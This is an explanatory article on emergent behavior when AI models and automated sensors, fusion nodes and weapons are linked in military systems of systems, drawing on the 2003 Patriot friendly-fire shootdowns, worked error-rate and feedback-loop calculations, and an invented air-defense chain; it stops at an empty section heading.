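# Emergent behavior of AI models integrated into military systems of systems

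## Military systems of systems and what emergent behavior means

A system of systems is a set of systems, each useful and managed on its own, connected to do something none of them does alone. Engineers call each member a constituent system. The usual military example is air defense. Radars, fighter aircraft, missile batteries and command posts do different jobs, and different offices buy and run them, but once linked by radio they can defend a region in ways no single battery could. According to the US Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* (2008), most military systems were already part of a system of systems, whether or not anyone recognized it, because commanders combine whatever sensors, weapons and platforms an objective requires.

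Emergent behavior is behavior of a whole system that comes from interactions between its parts and does not appear when each part is tested alone. It is older than AI, but armed forces are now putting AI models at the points where their systems meet. In June 2026 the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses) launched "Agent Network", a set of AI agents meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examine what such testing can cover. They distinguish three things that can be tested: the model, the agent (the model plus its memory, tools and control software), and the deployed system (several agents together with their human operators and the surrounding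 organization). They argue that some behavior arises only in the deployed system and is hard to attribute to any one component. They base this on published test practice and the known properties of AI agents, and ran no experiments of their own.

### One large system, or many

Most later work on systems of systems starts from the definition that Mark Maier, an engineer at the Aerospace Corporation, proposed in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998). Under this definition, a system of any size is a system of systems if its constituent systems pass two tests. Operational independence means that they would still do useful work for their own users if the whole were taken apart. Managerial independence means that separate organizations acquire them, and that they actually run on their own and continue to exist apart from the whole.

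A single missile fails both tests because its motor, body and sensor have no use apart from each other. An air-defense network passes if its radars, batteries and command centers can and do operate by themselves. The same network would fail if one owner bought and ran all of it and removed the redundancy that lets the parts work alone. The two versions could have much the same hardware but differ in who makes decisions about it.

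Engineers usually credit Maier with a longer list. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in an online reference work for systems engineers, gives five entries: the two kinds of independence, geographic distribution, evolutionary development and emergent behavior. Maier himself rejected geographic distribution as a test. He argued that independently developed and commanded systems aboard one ship make a system of systems, while a network spread over hundreds of square miles under a single buyer and a single commander does not. Distance matters more narrowly, because it limits what the parts can exchange. Neighboring machines can share power and fast wiring, but a radar and a battery fifty kilometers apart can share only messages, which take time to arrive.

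Managerial independence leads to evolutionary development, meaning that a system of systems is never finished. Its constituent systems join, leave and receive upgrades on their owners' schedules. Its configuration (the set of systems, software versions, settings and links connected at a given time) therefore keeps changing, often without any single person deciding that it should.

Operational independence also changes the configuration, and does so faster. Designers give air-defense networks many fallback modes so that they survive damage. Maier's list of these modes goes down to an antiaircraft gunner working alone with binoculars, and he notes that a network may have to drop from one mode to another suddenly in the middle of a battle. This is good design, but it also means that the network may fight in configurations other than the fully connected one.

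Maier points out that a system of systems always costs more than a single system built for the same purpose, because its members duplicate one another's abilities. Armed forces pay the extra cost because the members have other jobs. A destroyer that contributes its radar picture to a regional network still has to defend itself when it sails out of the network's range.

### Who can give orders to the parts

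Maier distinguished three types of system of systems by how much authority the center has over the members. The Department of Defense guide has four, listed here from most to least central control.

In a directed system of systems, a central manager builds and runs the whole for a set purpose. The constituent systems can operate alone but normally serve that purpose. The department's main example was Future Combat Systems, an Army modernization program that developed its constituent systems for a common objective from the start.

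An acknowledged system of systems has its own manager, objectives and funding, but its member systems also keep theirs, so the manager has to negotiate for every change. The Air Operations Center, from which US air commanders run a campaign, developed in roughly this way. The Air Force noticed that a critical suite of systems was coming together without coordinated planning and put an organization in charge of the whole, while the individual systems kept their owners. The Defense Department saw this type becoming more common because the department was asking for joint capabilities while still funding individual platforms.

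The members of a collaborative system of systems agree on its purposes, but no one has the authority to compel them. The Defense Department's example is military "communities of interest", in which representatives of separate programs volunteer to settle how they will share data. A virtual system of systems has neither a central authority nor an agreed purpose. The Global Information Grid, the Pentagon's worldwide collection of networks, was an example, and a system could become part of it simply by being online.

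Maier put most integrated air defense in the directed class, since its members share a chain of command and their crews share training. But he warned that central control weakens each time a network crosses an administrative boundary, such as the one between an army and an air force. If the builders treat a collaborative arrangement as a directed one, they have less control than they believe and count on cooperation that will not reliably occur. Involving a commercial AI vendor or an ally adds another such boundary. In one of the scenarios that Richard and colleagues sketch, each nation in a coalition has an AI system that works under its own rules of engagement and classification rules, while a further AI system merges their outputs for joint decisions. In Maier's terms this arrangement is collaborative at best, though an organization chart might show it as one system.

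The question has remained relevant since 2008. George Mason University's *Update to the Department of Defense Systems Engineering Guide* describes a revision of the guide that began in 2025 because systems of systems are expected to dominate nearly all future mission areas.

### Kinds of emergence

Definitions of emergent behavior tend to conflate where a behavior comes from with whether anyone predicted it. The Department of Defense guide, for example, has a working definition under which behavior is emergent if it is unexpected or if knowledge of the constituent parts is not enough to predict it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, defines it as system-level behavior that arises from the components' interaction and that nobody can deduce or explain from the individual components. For a tester,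 the behavior's origin is the useful part of the definition, because whether anyone predicts it depends on who was looking and how hard. If an engineer correctly predicts that two systems will misfire together, the misfire still comes from their interaction, and a test of either system alone would still miss it.

The philosophy paper *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) frames the prediction question more precisely, for a system whose small parts follow a known rule of change. A large-scale state of that system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step and observing the result. External conditions include the starting state and anything that later enters from outside.

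Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive when exactly three of its eight neighbors are alive. A living cell survives with two or three living neighbors and otherwise dies. Although the rule is simple, one starting pattern of just five cells, the R pentomino, keeps changing for a long time and throws off smaller patterns that travel across the grid. The rule gives no quick way to tell whether the pattern will grow forever. The known way to find out is to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau stresses that even a being with unlimited computing speed would have to simulate the pattern, though it would finish sooner.

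Strong emergence is a much bolder claim. In the version that Bedau criticizes, the whole acquires a causal power over its parts that does not come from anything the parts do. Bedau grants that this is logically possible but calls it "uncomfortably like magic", and could find no active research program that used it. By contrast, *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002) treats strong and weak emergence as quite different concepts and considers both extremely important. The dispute matters for theories of mind, but military engineering does not need to settle it. When a network of radars, software and trained crews fires at the wrong aircraft, the failure can be explained by what each part did and what it received from the others. Many such failures are even simpler than the Game of Life, and someone who compared the specifications of the two systems involved could have predicted them by hand.

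A good simulation could in principle predict nearly everything that goes wrong between connected military systems. But it would need the actual rules that every part follows, and in a system of systems those rules belong to different owners who change them at different times. It would also need the external conditions, which in war include an enemy looking for inputs that nobody simulated. The Department of Defense allowed for this in its explanation of "not predictable," which covers cases where checking every path through all the functions and data of all the systems would be impossible, and cases where it would merely take too much time and money. The department still recommended modeling and simulation, because a complete test of the assembled force may be infeasible, but it warned that showing a model to be valid is itself hard.

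Emergent behavior can also be intentional. Maier gives two examples that are designed into an air-defense network. The network can choose which battery fires at which target based on the state of the whole battle, and it can switch its radars on selectively so that an attacker has difficulty targeting any one of them. In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, Daniel Trusilo of the University of St. Gallen argues that coordination may make each drone in a swarm less predictable while making the swarm as a whole more reliable, partly because it is harder for a defender to stop. Trusilo offers no trial data, so the size of the gain is unknown. The mechanism is plausible, because if every drone picks its path from the positions of its neighbors, the loss of one changes the paths of several others and the group still covers the area. An inspector who tested one drone for steady, repeatable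 flight would mark it down for the adjustments that make the swarm work. Tests of single parts can therefore pass parts that combine badly and fail parts that combine well.

### An invented air-defense chain

An invented chain helps illustrate the testing problem. It consists of a radar classifier, a track-fusion node, a language-model decision aid, a human commander and an interceptor battery. Real networks contain similar parts, but no country fields this chain, and its owners, schedules and tests are fictional.

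Suppose an aircraft comes within range of the radar, which turns once every four seconds and gets one echo from the aircraft on each turn. At 250 meters per second the aircraft moves a kilometer between echoes, so the radar's software has to match each new echo to an earlier one. It predicts where the aircraft should be and looks for an echo close to that spot. The result is a track, a running estimate of where one object is, how it moves and what it is. A ship's radar may be following the same aircraft with its own track, which gives a slightly different position. Track fusion combines the reports from several sensors into one track per object, so that the commander's screen doesn't show the same aircraft twice.

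A track shows that something is there, but not whose it is. One way to find out is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Despite its name, IFF can identify only friends. A correct answer is strong evidence of a friend, but no answer is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft also fails to answer if its equipment is broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong code, and civilian aircraft do not carry the military codes.

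The parts exchange tracks and identities over data links, which are radio networks that carry messages between machines in an agreed format. NATO forces use one called Link 16. An agreed format lets equipment from different makers work together, but it also determines what the receiver can learn. In the invented chain, the fusion node's message has a field for identity, which can read friend, neutral, unknown or hostile, but no field for how close the decision was. Maier held that the communication standards are the architecture of a system of systems, because they are almost the only thing a central designer controls. He also repeated an old engineering maxim that the greatest leverage and the greatest dangers are both at the interfaces.

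| Part | Receives | Sends | Owner and updates | Component test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar classifier, a neural network inside a surveillance radar | Radar echoes | Position, speed and type of each object, with a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be hostile | Air force; a contractor retrains it twice a year | Testers replay recorded echoes from known aircraft and count the errors |
| Track-fusion node | Reports from this radar, a ship's radar and the battery's own radar; IFF replies | One track per object, with an identity | Joint command; new software once a year | Testers feed in a file of sensor reports and count missing, doubled and misidentified tracks |
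| Language-model decision aid | Tracks, flight plans, intelligence notes, the day's orders | A ranked list of threats, each with a recommended action and a few sentences of reasons | Headquarters software office; a commercial vendor replaces the model every few weeks | Officers write scenarios and grade the rankings and the reasons |
| Human commander | The ranked list, a map of the tracks, voice reports | An order to engage, hold fire or investigate | Army, which trains and certifies officers; a new one takes over at each change of watch | Examiners run a simulator session and compare the decisions with the rules of engagement |
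| Interceptor battery | The order and the track number of the target | A missile; reports on the result and on missiles left | Army; upgrades every few years | Crews fire at target drones whose position the test range supplies |

A decision aid is software that ranks, recommends or summarizes for a human who decides. The one in this chain resembles an AI system in Richard and colleagues' scenarios that maintains the shared picture for a group of warships and chooses which ships and sensors to query to fill the gaps. Such an aid differs from the older equipment around it in two ways. First, it reads and writes ordinary language, so no fixed format limits what it can pass on or misread. Second, it may keep notes from one watch to the next. Richard and colleagues point out that if it does, it can change without anyone installing anything, so the aid in use today is no longer quite the one testers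 examined last week.

Information also flows back up the chain. The battery's radar reports to the fusion node, its count of remaining missiles goes to the decision aid, and the commander's orders change the aid's next inputs. If the classifier, fusion node, decision aid and battery each have three software versions in service at the same time in different places, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible combinations, not counting differences in settings or broken links.

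### Passing every test

Every entry in the last column of the table is a component test, in which the tester supplies the inputs to one model or system. In an integrated test, real or simulated constituent systems supply one another's inputs, so the decision aid has to work with the tracks the fusion node actually produces.

A routine update can show the difference. Suppose the contractor retrains the radar classifier and runs the usual test on 1,000 recorded friendly aircraft, which counts an error whenever one gets a hostile score above 0.9. The old version made 8 errors and the new one makes 5, so the air force accepts it. But the fusion node, which belongs to someone else, treats any aircraft that has not answered IFF as hostile once its score passes 0.8. The old version gave 10 of the 1,000 friendly aircraft scores above 0.8, while the new one, which distributes its scores differently,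 gives 30 of them such scores. For friendly aircraft with a failed IFF set, the false-hostile rate at the fusion node (the share of friendly objects that a system labels hostile) has therefore risen from 1 percent to 3 percent. The fusion node's own test does not catch this because it uses sensor reports from before the retraining. Neither owner could find a fault by testing its own part alone.

Established test practice mostly assumes that emergent behavior stays small. Richard and colleagues extracted 240 test and evaluation practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them. One is that evidence about a component remains valid after integration. Confidence in the invented chain would depend almost entirely on that assumption. The classifier, fusion node, decision aid, commander and battery can each hold a current and accurate certificate,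 but those certificates may not show how the chain will behave as a whole.

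## Errors passed along a chain of automated systems

A component's test results can stop applying after integration because its inputs change. Testers usually supply tidy inputs, in which each object has one track, each report has the right time, and no field is blank. In service, the inputs come from the upstream system, with whatever delays, duplicates and gaps it produces. This change, known as input shift, can make the component give worse answers even if it works exactly as it did in the test.

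Even a short delay can do this. In the invented air-defense chain, the aircraft travels one kilometer in the four seconds between radar echoes. Suppose one report reaches the fusion node two seconds late, the next arrives on time, and the node records arrival times instead of measurement times. The two positions are a kilometer apart but the recorded times are only two seconds apart, so the node calculates a speed of 500 meters per second. The radar measured both positions correctly, but the subsonic aircraft now appears supersonic. Any downstream software that uses speed to tell aircraft from missiles starts from a wrong number.

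The node can also create two tracks for one aircraft if it fails to match a ship's report with the radar's. The aircraft's IFF reply then attaches to only one track, and the other looks like an object that has never identified itself. A similar error can occur if a link drops the IFF field and the receiving software fills the blank with "no reply". A friendly aircraft that nobody queried then looks like one that was queried and didn't reply.

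### Stale tracks

Suppose the joint command adds a second classifier to the chain, one that reads the fused tracks and labels each object friendly or hostile. Its component test uses clean, recently updated tracks and finds a false-hostile rate of 0.1 percent. On stale tracks, which have gone several seconds without an update, the rate would be 10 percent, but the classifier's specification covers only fresh ones. The fusion node's specification, written by another office, allows up to 5 percent of tracks to be stale under heavy load. When the node is that busy, the classifier's false-hostile rate in service is

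0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.095% + 0.5% = 0.595%,

or about six times the tested figure. Neither part has broken its specification.

Stale tracks make up 5 percent of the traffic here and cause 84 percent of the false labels. If the contractor halves the classifier's error rate on clean tracks, the rate in service falls only from 0.595 to about 0.55 percent. If the owner of the fusion node halves the share of stale tracks, it falls to about 0.35 percent. The contractor therefore gets a better component test result for an improvement that hardly matters in service, while the more useful repair belongs to an office whose own test shows nothing wrong. The node is also busiest when the most objects are in the air, which may well be during an attack.

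### When almost everything in the sky is friendly

A commander who sees a hostile label needs to know how likely it is to be right, which depends on the ratio of friendly objects to enemies as well as the classifier's error rates. If there are 4,000 friendly objects for each enemy, a classifier with a false-hostile rate of 0.1 percent wrongly labels an average of four of them hostile. If it also detects 99 percent of enemies, it adds an average of 0.99 correct hostile labels, so about 80 percent of its hostile labels are wrong (4 out of 4.99).

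| Friendly objects per enemy | False-hostile rate | Wrong hostile labels per enemy present | Correct hostile labels per enemy present | Share of hostile labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.1% | 4 | 0.99 | 80% |
| 4,000 | 0.595% | 23.8 | 0.99 | 96% |

The first row shows test results from replaying equal numbers of friendly and enemy recordings. The second row shows the same classifier, with the same error rates, facing a different mix of friendly and enemy aircraft. Stale tracks then raise the share of wrong labels to 96 percent.

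The ratio of 4,000 to one comes from the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles over 30 days. Because the ratio compares flights with missile engagements, the mix of aircraft and missiles on any one battery's screen may have been quite different.

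About 60 Patriot fire units took part, up to 40 of them American and 22 from four other countries. A fire unit is a battery with its own radar, control station and launchers. If each of the 41,000 flights had passed each of 60 units once, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for error, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three errors. The Defense Science Board gave a less precise estimate, putting the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions.

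Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of these engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and the Board judged the missile defense a substantial success. The two shootdowns amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they were also two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18 percent. The Army general in charge of air-defense training found the 18 percent rate unacceptable.

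### The Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming directly at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The crew fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed, and killed both men aboard.

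The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) traces the loss to several simultaneous conditions. Patriot's programmed criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado matched these criteria as it started its descent. Its IFF set had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The ground crew had checked the set before engine start and found it working.

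The battery had a second way to recognize friendly aircraft. All coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 as well as the encrypted Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that the missing data link would normally have carried both the codes and identifications made by other sensors. Without it, the battery depended on Mode 4 alone, which had failed on the aircraft. McCarthy also notes that the Tornado correctly followed the approach procedure, which did not account for the locations of the Patriot batteries.

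The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide and thinks the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. A later Army study puts the decision time at less than ten seconds, and the public record does not resolve the discrepancy. US investigators found no negligence, according to the Pentagon's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

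### The F/A-18

On April 2, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying south from a bombing mission over Baghdad. An E-3 radar aircraft tracked them and reported them as friendly. Patriot units also tracked them but classified them as unknown and never linked their own tracks to the E-3's, according to CNA (2018), a research organization that analyzes US military operations. The correct identification was therefore already in the network, but the Patriot system treated the E-3's track as a separate object.

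*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) describes a US Central Command summary of what happened next. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command center, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. The reports made everyone involved "increasingly confident". Two batteries and a command center seemed to agree, but reports shared over a network are not always independent.

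The last step followed from a safety measure. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before a missile was fired. The batteries' software stayed in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a human stops it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* how the two settings combined. The officer directing the battle at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. That order in effect gave permission to fire to a battery in automatic mode with a missile track on its screen, and the first available launcher fired. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

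CNA counts several human errors here, including that the operator did not examine the track data or the available friendly identification. Hawley answers that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The two accounts are compatible, and reporting from the time suggests that the outcome depended largely on how many seconds a crew had to decide. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a CBS 11 News report by a journalist who had traveled with the battalion, describes a second battery about 100 miles to the south. Its screen also showed the other F/A-18 as a missile, and it received orders to launch. Because the battery was farther back, its officers had time to study the flight data, and they held their fire. The report relies on unnamed Army sources for this account.

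### The F-16

In the third incident, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery's radar after the Patriot system had targeted the aircraft, FlightGlobal reported. The pilot believed the radar belonged to an enemy missile system.

UPI (2003) reported that White's last email home had named American Patriots among the main dangers of the flight. According to Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, many allied pilots feared the Patriot more than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile. A battery that mistakes friendly aircraft for enemies therefore endangers itself too, because an aircraft it targets may shoot back. A test that counts only the battery's wrongful launches would leave out this risk.

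### Missiles that were not there

In 2003, some of the missiles shown on Patriot screens were misidentified aircraft, and others did not exist. Military.com's *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) reports that soldiers saw false missile tracks hundreds of times before and during the invasion of Iraq, and often had only malfunctioning cell phones to check them with other batteries. In one incident, a contractor's employee burst into a command post shouting at the crew not to shoot. Soldiers there said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

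*An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, a set of slides by MIT physicist Theodore Postol, proposes a cause involving two similar radars that track the same aircraft in the same operating mode. A radar measures distance by timing its own pulse out and back. If the first radar also picks up the second radar's pulse bouncing off the aircraft and treats it as its own, it calculates a second object at the wrong distance. An echo that arrives 0.1 milliseconds after the radar's own puts the false object 15 kilometers beyond the aircraft. Light travels 30 kilometers in that time, and the radar halves the distance to account for the return trip.

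The false object lies on the same line of sight, so it is also higher. An aircraft 20 kilometers from the radar at a height of 10 kilometers would produce a ghost 35 kilometers away at a height of 17.5 kilometers. The ghost moves as the aircraft moves. Postol calculated that for some aircraft heights and distances between radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

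This is a hypothesis, as the title of the slides indicates. Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is partly consistent with it, because he attributes the missile track to electromagnetic interference and says that no missile existed. On his reading, the interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18. CNA instead says that the system misclassified the aircraft itself. Soldiers told Riggs that they had never seen such false tracks before operating in Kuwait, where many batteries stood close together. But a battery in Jordan had reported false tracks before the war, and Postol's mechanism explains those only if a second, similar radar was within range there.

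The idea fits the Tornado case less well. Dawn reported Postol's view that the crew had fired at a ghost and that the interceptor then homed in on the aircraft. The British inquiry, however, found that the system had tracked the Tornado and that the aircraft's flight profile met the criteria for a missile. The Defense Science Board concluded that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. According to Riggs, none of the electronic data recorders in the battalion involved in the F/A-18 loss was working.

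### What the investigators blamed

The Defense Science Board still identified three shortfalls, the first of which was IFF. Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Identification failures remain a problem. In early March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during the US-Israeli campaign against Iran. Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026) notes that all six crew members survived. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* left open whether a Kuwaiti fighter or a Patriot battery had fired, and whether all three jets had failed to answer IFF. Until those facts are public, the case provides little evidence about AI.

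The second shortfall was in situational awareness, each unit's knowledge of what was around it. Planners tended to assume that Patriot, the E-3 and the Navy's Aegis ships routinely exchanged data and matched their tracks. The Board found that the links, the ability to match tracks and the overall design for sharing information did not exist, and that a battery could be "very much alone". The F/A-18's friendly track, for example, went unmatched.

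The third was a mismatch between how Patriot operated and the conditions in Iraq. Its operating procedure was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust it, which suits a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, Patriot was assigned only missile defense and self-defense, with no role against aircraft, but it operated among many friendly aircraft. The Board wanted operators to have more control.

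The mismatch is a case of input shift at the level of a whole weapon, and Hawley describes how it arose. An engineer at the manufacturer told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are more objects and they are harder to tell apart. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army considered it a success.

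The Army Research Laboratory studied the shootdowns at the Army's request, and its findings are mostly about people. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests before the war had shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and information about it never reached operator training. The developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but no one tested whether they could.

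Operators were poorly placed to catch the software's errors. Training emphasized "rote drills", in the words of the Army's board of inquiry, and units often put inexperienced people in key positions. Over the years, crews had gone from working the system by hand to supervising an automatic one, but the Army had not changed its training and testing to match. The operators' own error rate was untested, and their information came from the software they were supposed to check.

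### What a test of one battery could have shown

Tests of a single battery or aircraft could have exposed several of these failures. Testers could have replayed a friendly aircraft descending steeply with no IFF response, and the broad missile criteria would have mislabeled it as a missile. They could have put a battery in automatic mode and given it a missile track, and it would have fired when they moved the launchers from standby to ready. A simulator session with false tracks would have measured how often crews caught them. A check of the settings would have found the missing Mode 1 codes, and a test of the Tornado's equipment could have exposed its silent power failure.

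These tests are easier to propose in hindsight. Someone has to think of the right input for each one, and testers focused on ballistic missiles have little reason to include a Tornado jet returning to base. Knowing the right input may not be enough. Riggs reports that the contractor's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, even though crews in the same battalion were seeing them.

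Testing a battery alone could not have revealed the failure to match its tracks with the E-3's, because that requires two sensors tracking the same aircraft. It also could not have revealed how two batteries and a command center reinforced one another's identification of the same apparent missile. A battery test might show that "ready" leads to a launch, but the test would have to include the battalion's officer to show that the officer meant something else by the word. The F-16's attack required an armed aircraft with a pilot who could misread the radar. If Postol is right about the ghosts, a battery tested with no similar radar nearby would not have produced any.

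Earlier joint exercises had given warning of the problem. Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a joint evaluation in March 2000, and an exercise in April 2002 again produced simulated engagements of friendly forces, according to a military spokesperson quoted in Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. An internal Army report that Riggs cites found that the units in Kuwait never received the wartime warning from Jordan, and that sharing it could have reduced the problem.

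After the war the Army wrote new software for Patriot and tested it in 2006 with a redesigned command post. Hawley's team took part in the test. Dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks, lost network connections and simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still common. The request to release the software to units mostly left out the human-performance problems seen in the test.

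## Feedback loops between automated systems

In a chain, an error passes through each system once. Military networks also carry information back upstream, so an error can return to the system where it began and go around again. Whether it shrinks or grows on each trip depends on all the systems in the loop together.

### Loop gain

Suppose a change of one unit in the first system's output makes a second system change its output by g1 units. For each unit of that change, the first system then changes its output by g2 units. One trip around the loop therefore multiplies the original disturbance by g1 × g2, which is the loop gain. The disturbance dies out if the loop gain is below 1. If the gain is above 1, the disturbance grows until a system reaches a limit or somebody steps in.

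A feedback loop forms in the invented air-defense chain if the fusion node labels tracks hostile more readily when the decision aid reports a higher threat level, and the aid raises the threat level as hostile tracks accumulate. If one extra point of threat makes the node label three more tracks hostile, and each of those raises the threat level by 0.25 points, the loop gain is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. A false alarm that initially adds one point leads to a further increase of 0.75 points, then 0.56, and so on. The loop is stable, but the total increase settles at 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 points.

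Now the vendor replaces the language model with one that adds 0.4 points per hostile track. The loop gain becomes 1.2, and a false alarm roughly doubles every four trips, or every 16 seconds if a trip takes one turn of the radar. Officers who grade the aid on a fixed list of tracks would see somewhat more cautious rankings and might well prefer them. The node's own test, with the threat level held constant, would show no change. Whether 0.4 is dangerous depends on the node. If the node added only two hostile tracks per point, the loop gain would be 0.8 and a false alarm would die out.

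Two booksellers' pricing programs formed a loop like this in 2011. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen recounts how a researcher in his laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, while the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

Eisen watched the page and worked out the sellers' pricing rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27 percent a day and doubled about every three days. Bordeebook listed its copy at $3,536,675.57 on the second day, and eight more rounds at that rate give almost exactly the peak price of $23,698,655.93.

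Both rules had a plausible commercial purpose. Profnath presumably wanted to undercut other sellers slightly. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, so it would need a margin to cover buying the other copy. Tested against a competitor with a fixed price, either program would set one sensible price and stop. Neither had a check for absurd results. The spiral ended when somebody noticed and profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's price then fell to $134.97, again 1.27 times profnath's, so its program was still following the same rule.

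### Corrections that arrive late

Many feedback loops in military equipment reduce an error. For example, a drone keeping station beside a ship measures how far it is out of position and flies back at a speed proportional to that distance. If the strength of the correction, k, is 2 per second, an error of 10 meters makes the drone fly back at 20 meters per second. The error shrinks smoothly to zero if the measurements are up to date, but if they are old, the drone keeps correcting an error it has already removed and overshoots.

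If the measurement is τ seconds old, and x(t) is the error at time t, the rule is

rate of change of x(t) = −k × x(t − τ).

The swings die out only if kτ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. At the limit, the drone swings forever, and each cycle lasts 4τ. Its information is then a quarter of a cycle old, so it flies fastest as it passes through the correct position, and the correction no longer reduces the swing. If the information is older still, the drone keeps accelerating after it passes the correct position, and the swings grow.

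| Strength k, per second | Delay τ, seconds | kτ | Size of each full swing compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.22 times, every 2.3 seconds |
| 2 | 0.785 | 1.57 | The same, every 3.1 seconds |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 times, every 3.8 seconds |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.22 times, every 4.7 seconds |

Suppose the maker tests the drone using the drone's own camera, which takes half a second to process each image. The drone passes (first row). In service, it instead gets its position from the ship's radar, which has the same processing time, over a data link that adds another half second (third row). The link may meet its specification, but this drone could tolerate only 0.29 seconds more delay. The operator can restore stability by halving k (last row), but the drone then takes twice as long to get back into place. The true limit is lower than the formula gives, because a real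 drone needs time to change speed.

In a loop that amplifies, by contrast, a longer delay only slows the growth. The booksellers' programs completed the loop once a day, so Eisen had more than a week to watch the price climb. At one round per second, the last eight rounds would have taken eight seconds.

### Circular reporting

In a third kind of loop, a system receives its own information back and counts it as new evidence. Suppose a radar reports an object as hostile, and the fusion node passes the report to a ship. The ship's combat system adds the identity to its own track and broadcasts that track to everyone, including the fusion node, which records it as confirmation. But the ship has added no evidence, since its identification came from the same radar report. Engineers call this circular reporting or double counting.

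Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much a node overestimates a threat when it counts the same report more than once. Suppose one object in ten of this kind is hostile, so the odds before any report are 1 to 9. Suppose also that a hostile report is four times as likely for a hostile object as for a friendly one. This factor, the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds, so one report gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 31 percent. If the node counts that report three times, it multiplies by 4 three times and gets 64 to 9, or 88 percent, even though no sensor has looked at the object again. Counting the report twice more would raise the probability above 99 percent.

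The figure of 88 percent would be correct if the three reports were independent, so the only error is that the node treats them as independent. Messages in this hypothetical chain have a field for identity but none for origin, so the node cannot distinguish independent reports from repeated ones. Similarly, before the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003, the command center's missile label only repeated a battery's report.

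Counting the same measurement more than once also makes position estimates look more accurate than they are. If a radar's measurement has a typical error of 100 meters, combining four independent measurements of that quality reduces the error to 50 meters. A node that counts one measurement four times also calculates an error of 50 meters, although the real error is still 100. It then searches too small an area for the next echo, may miss it, and may start a second track for the same aircraft.

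### Preventing double counting

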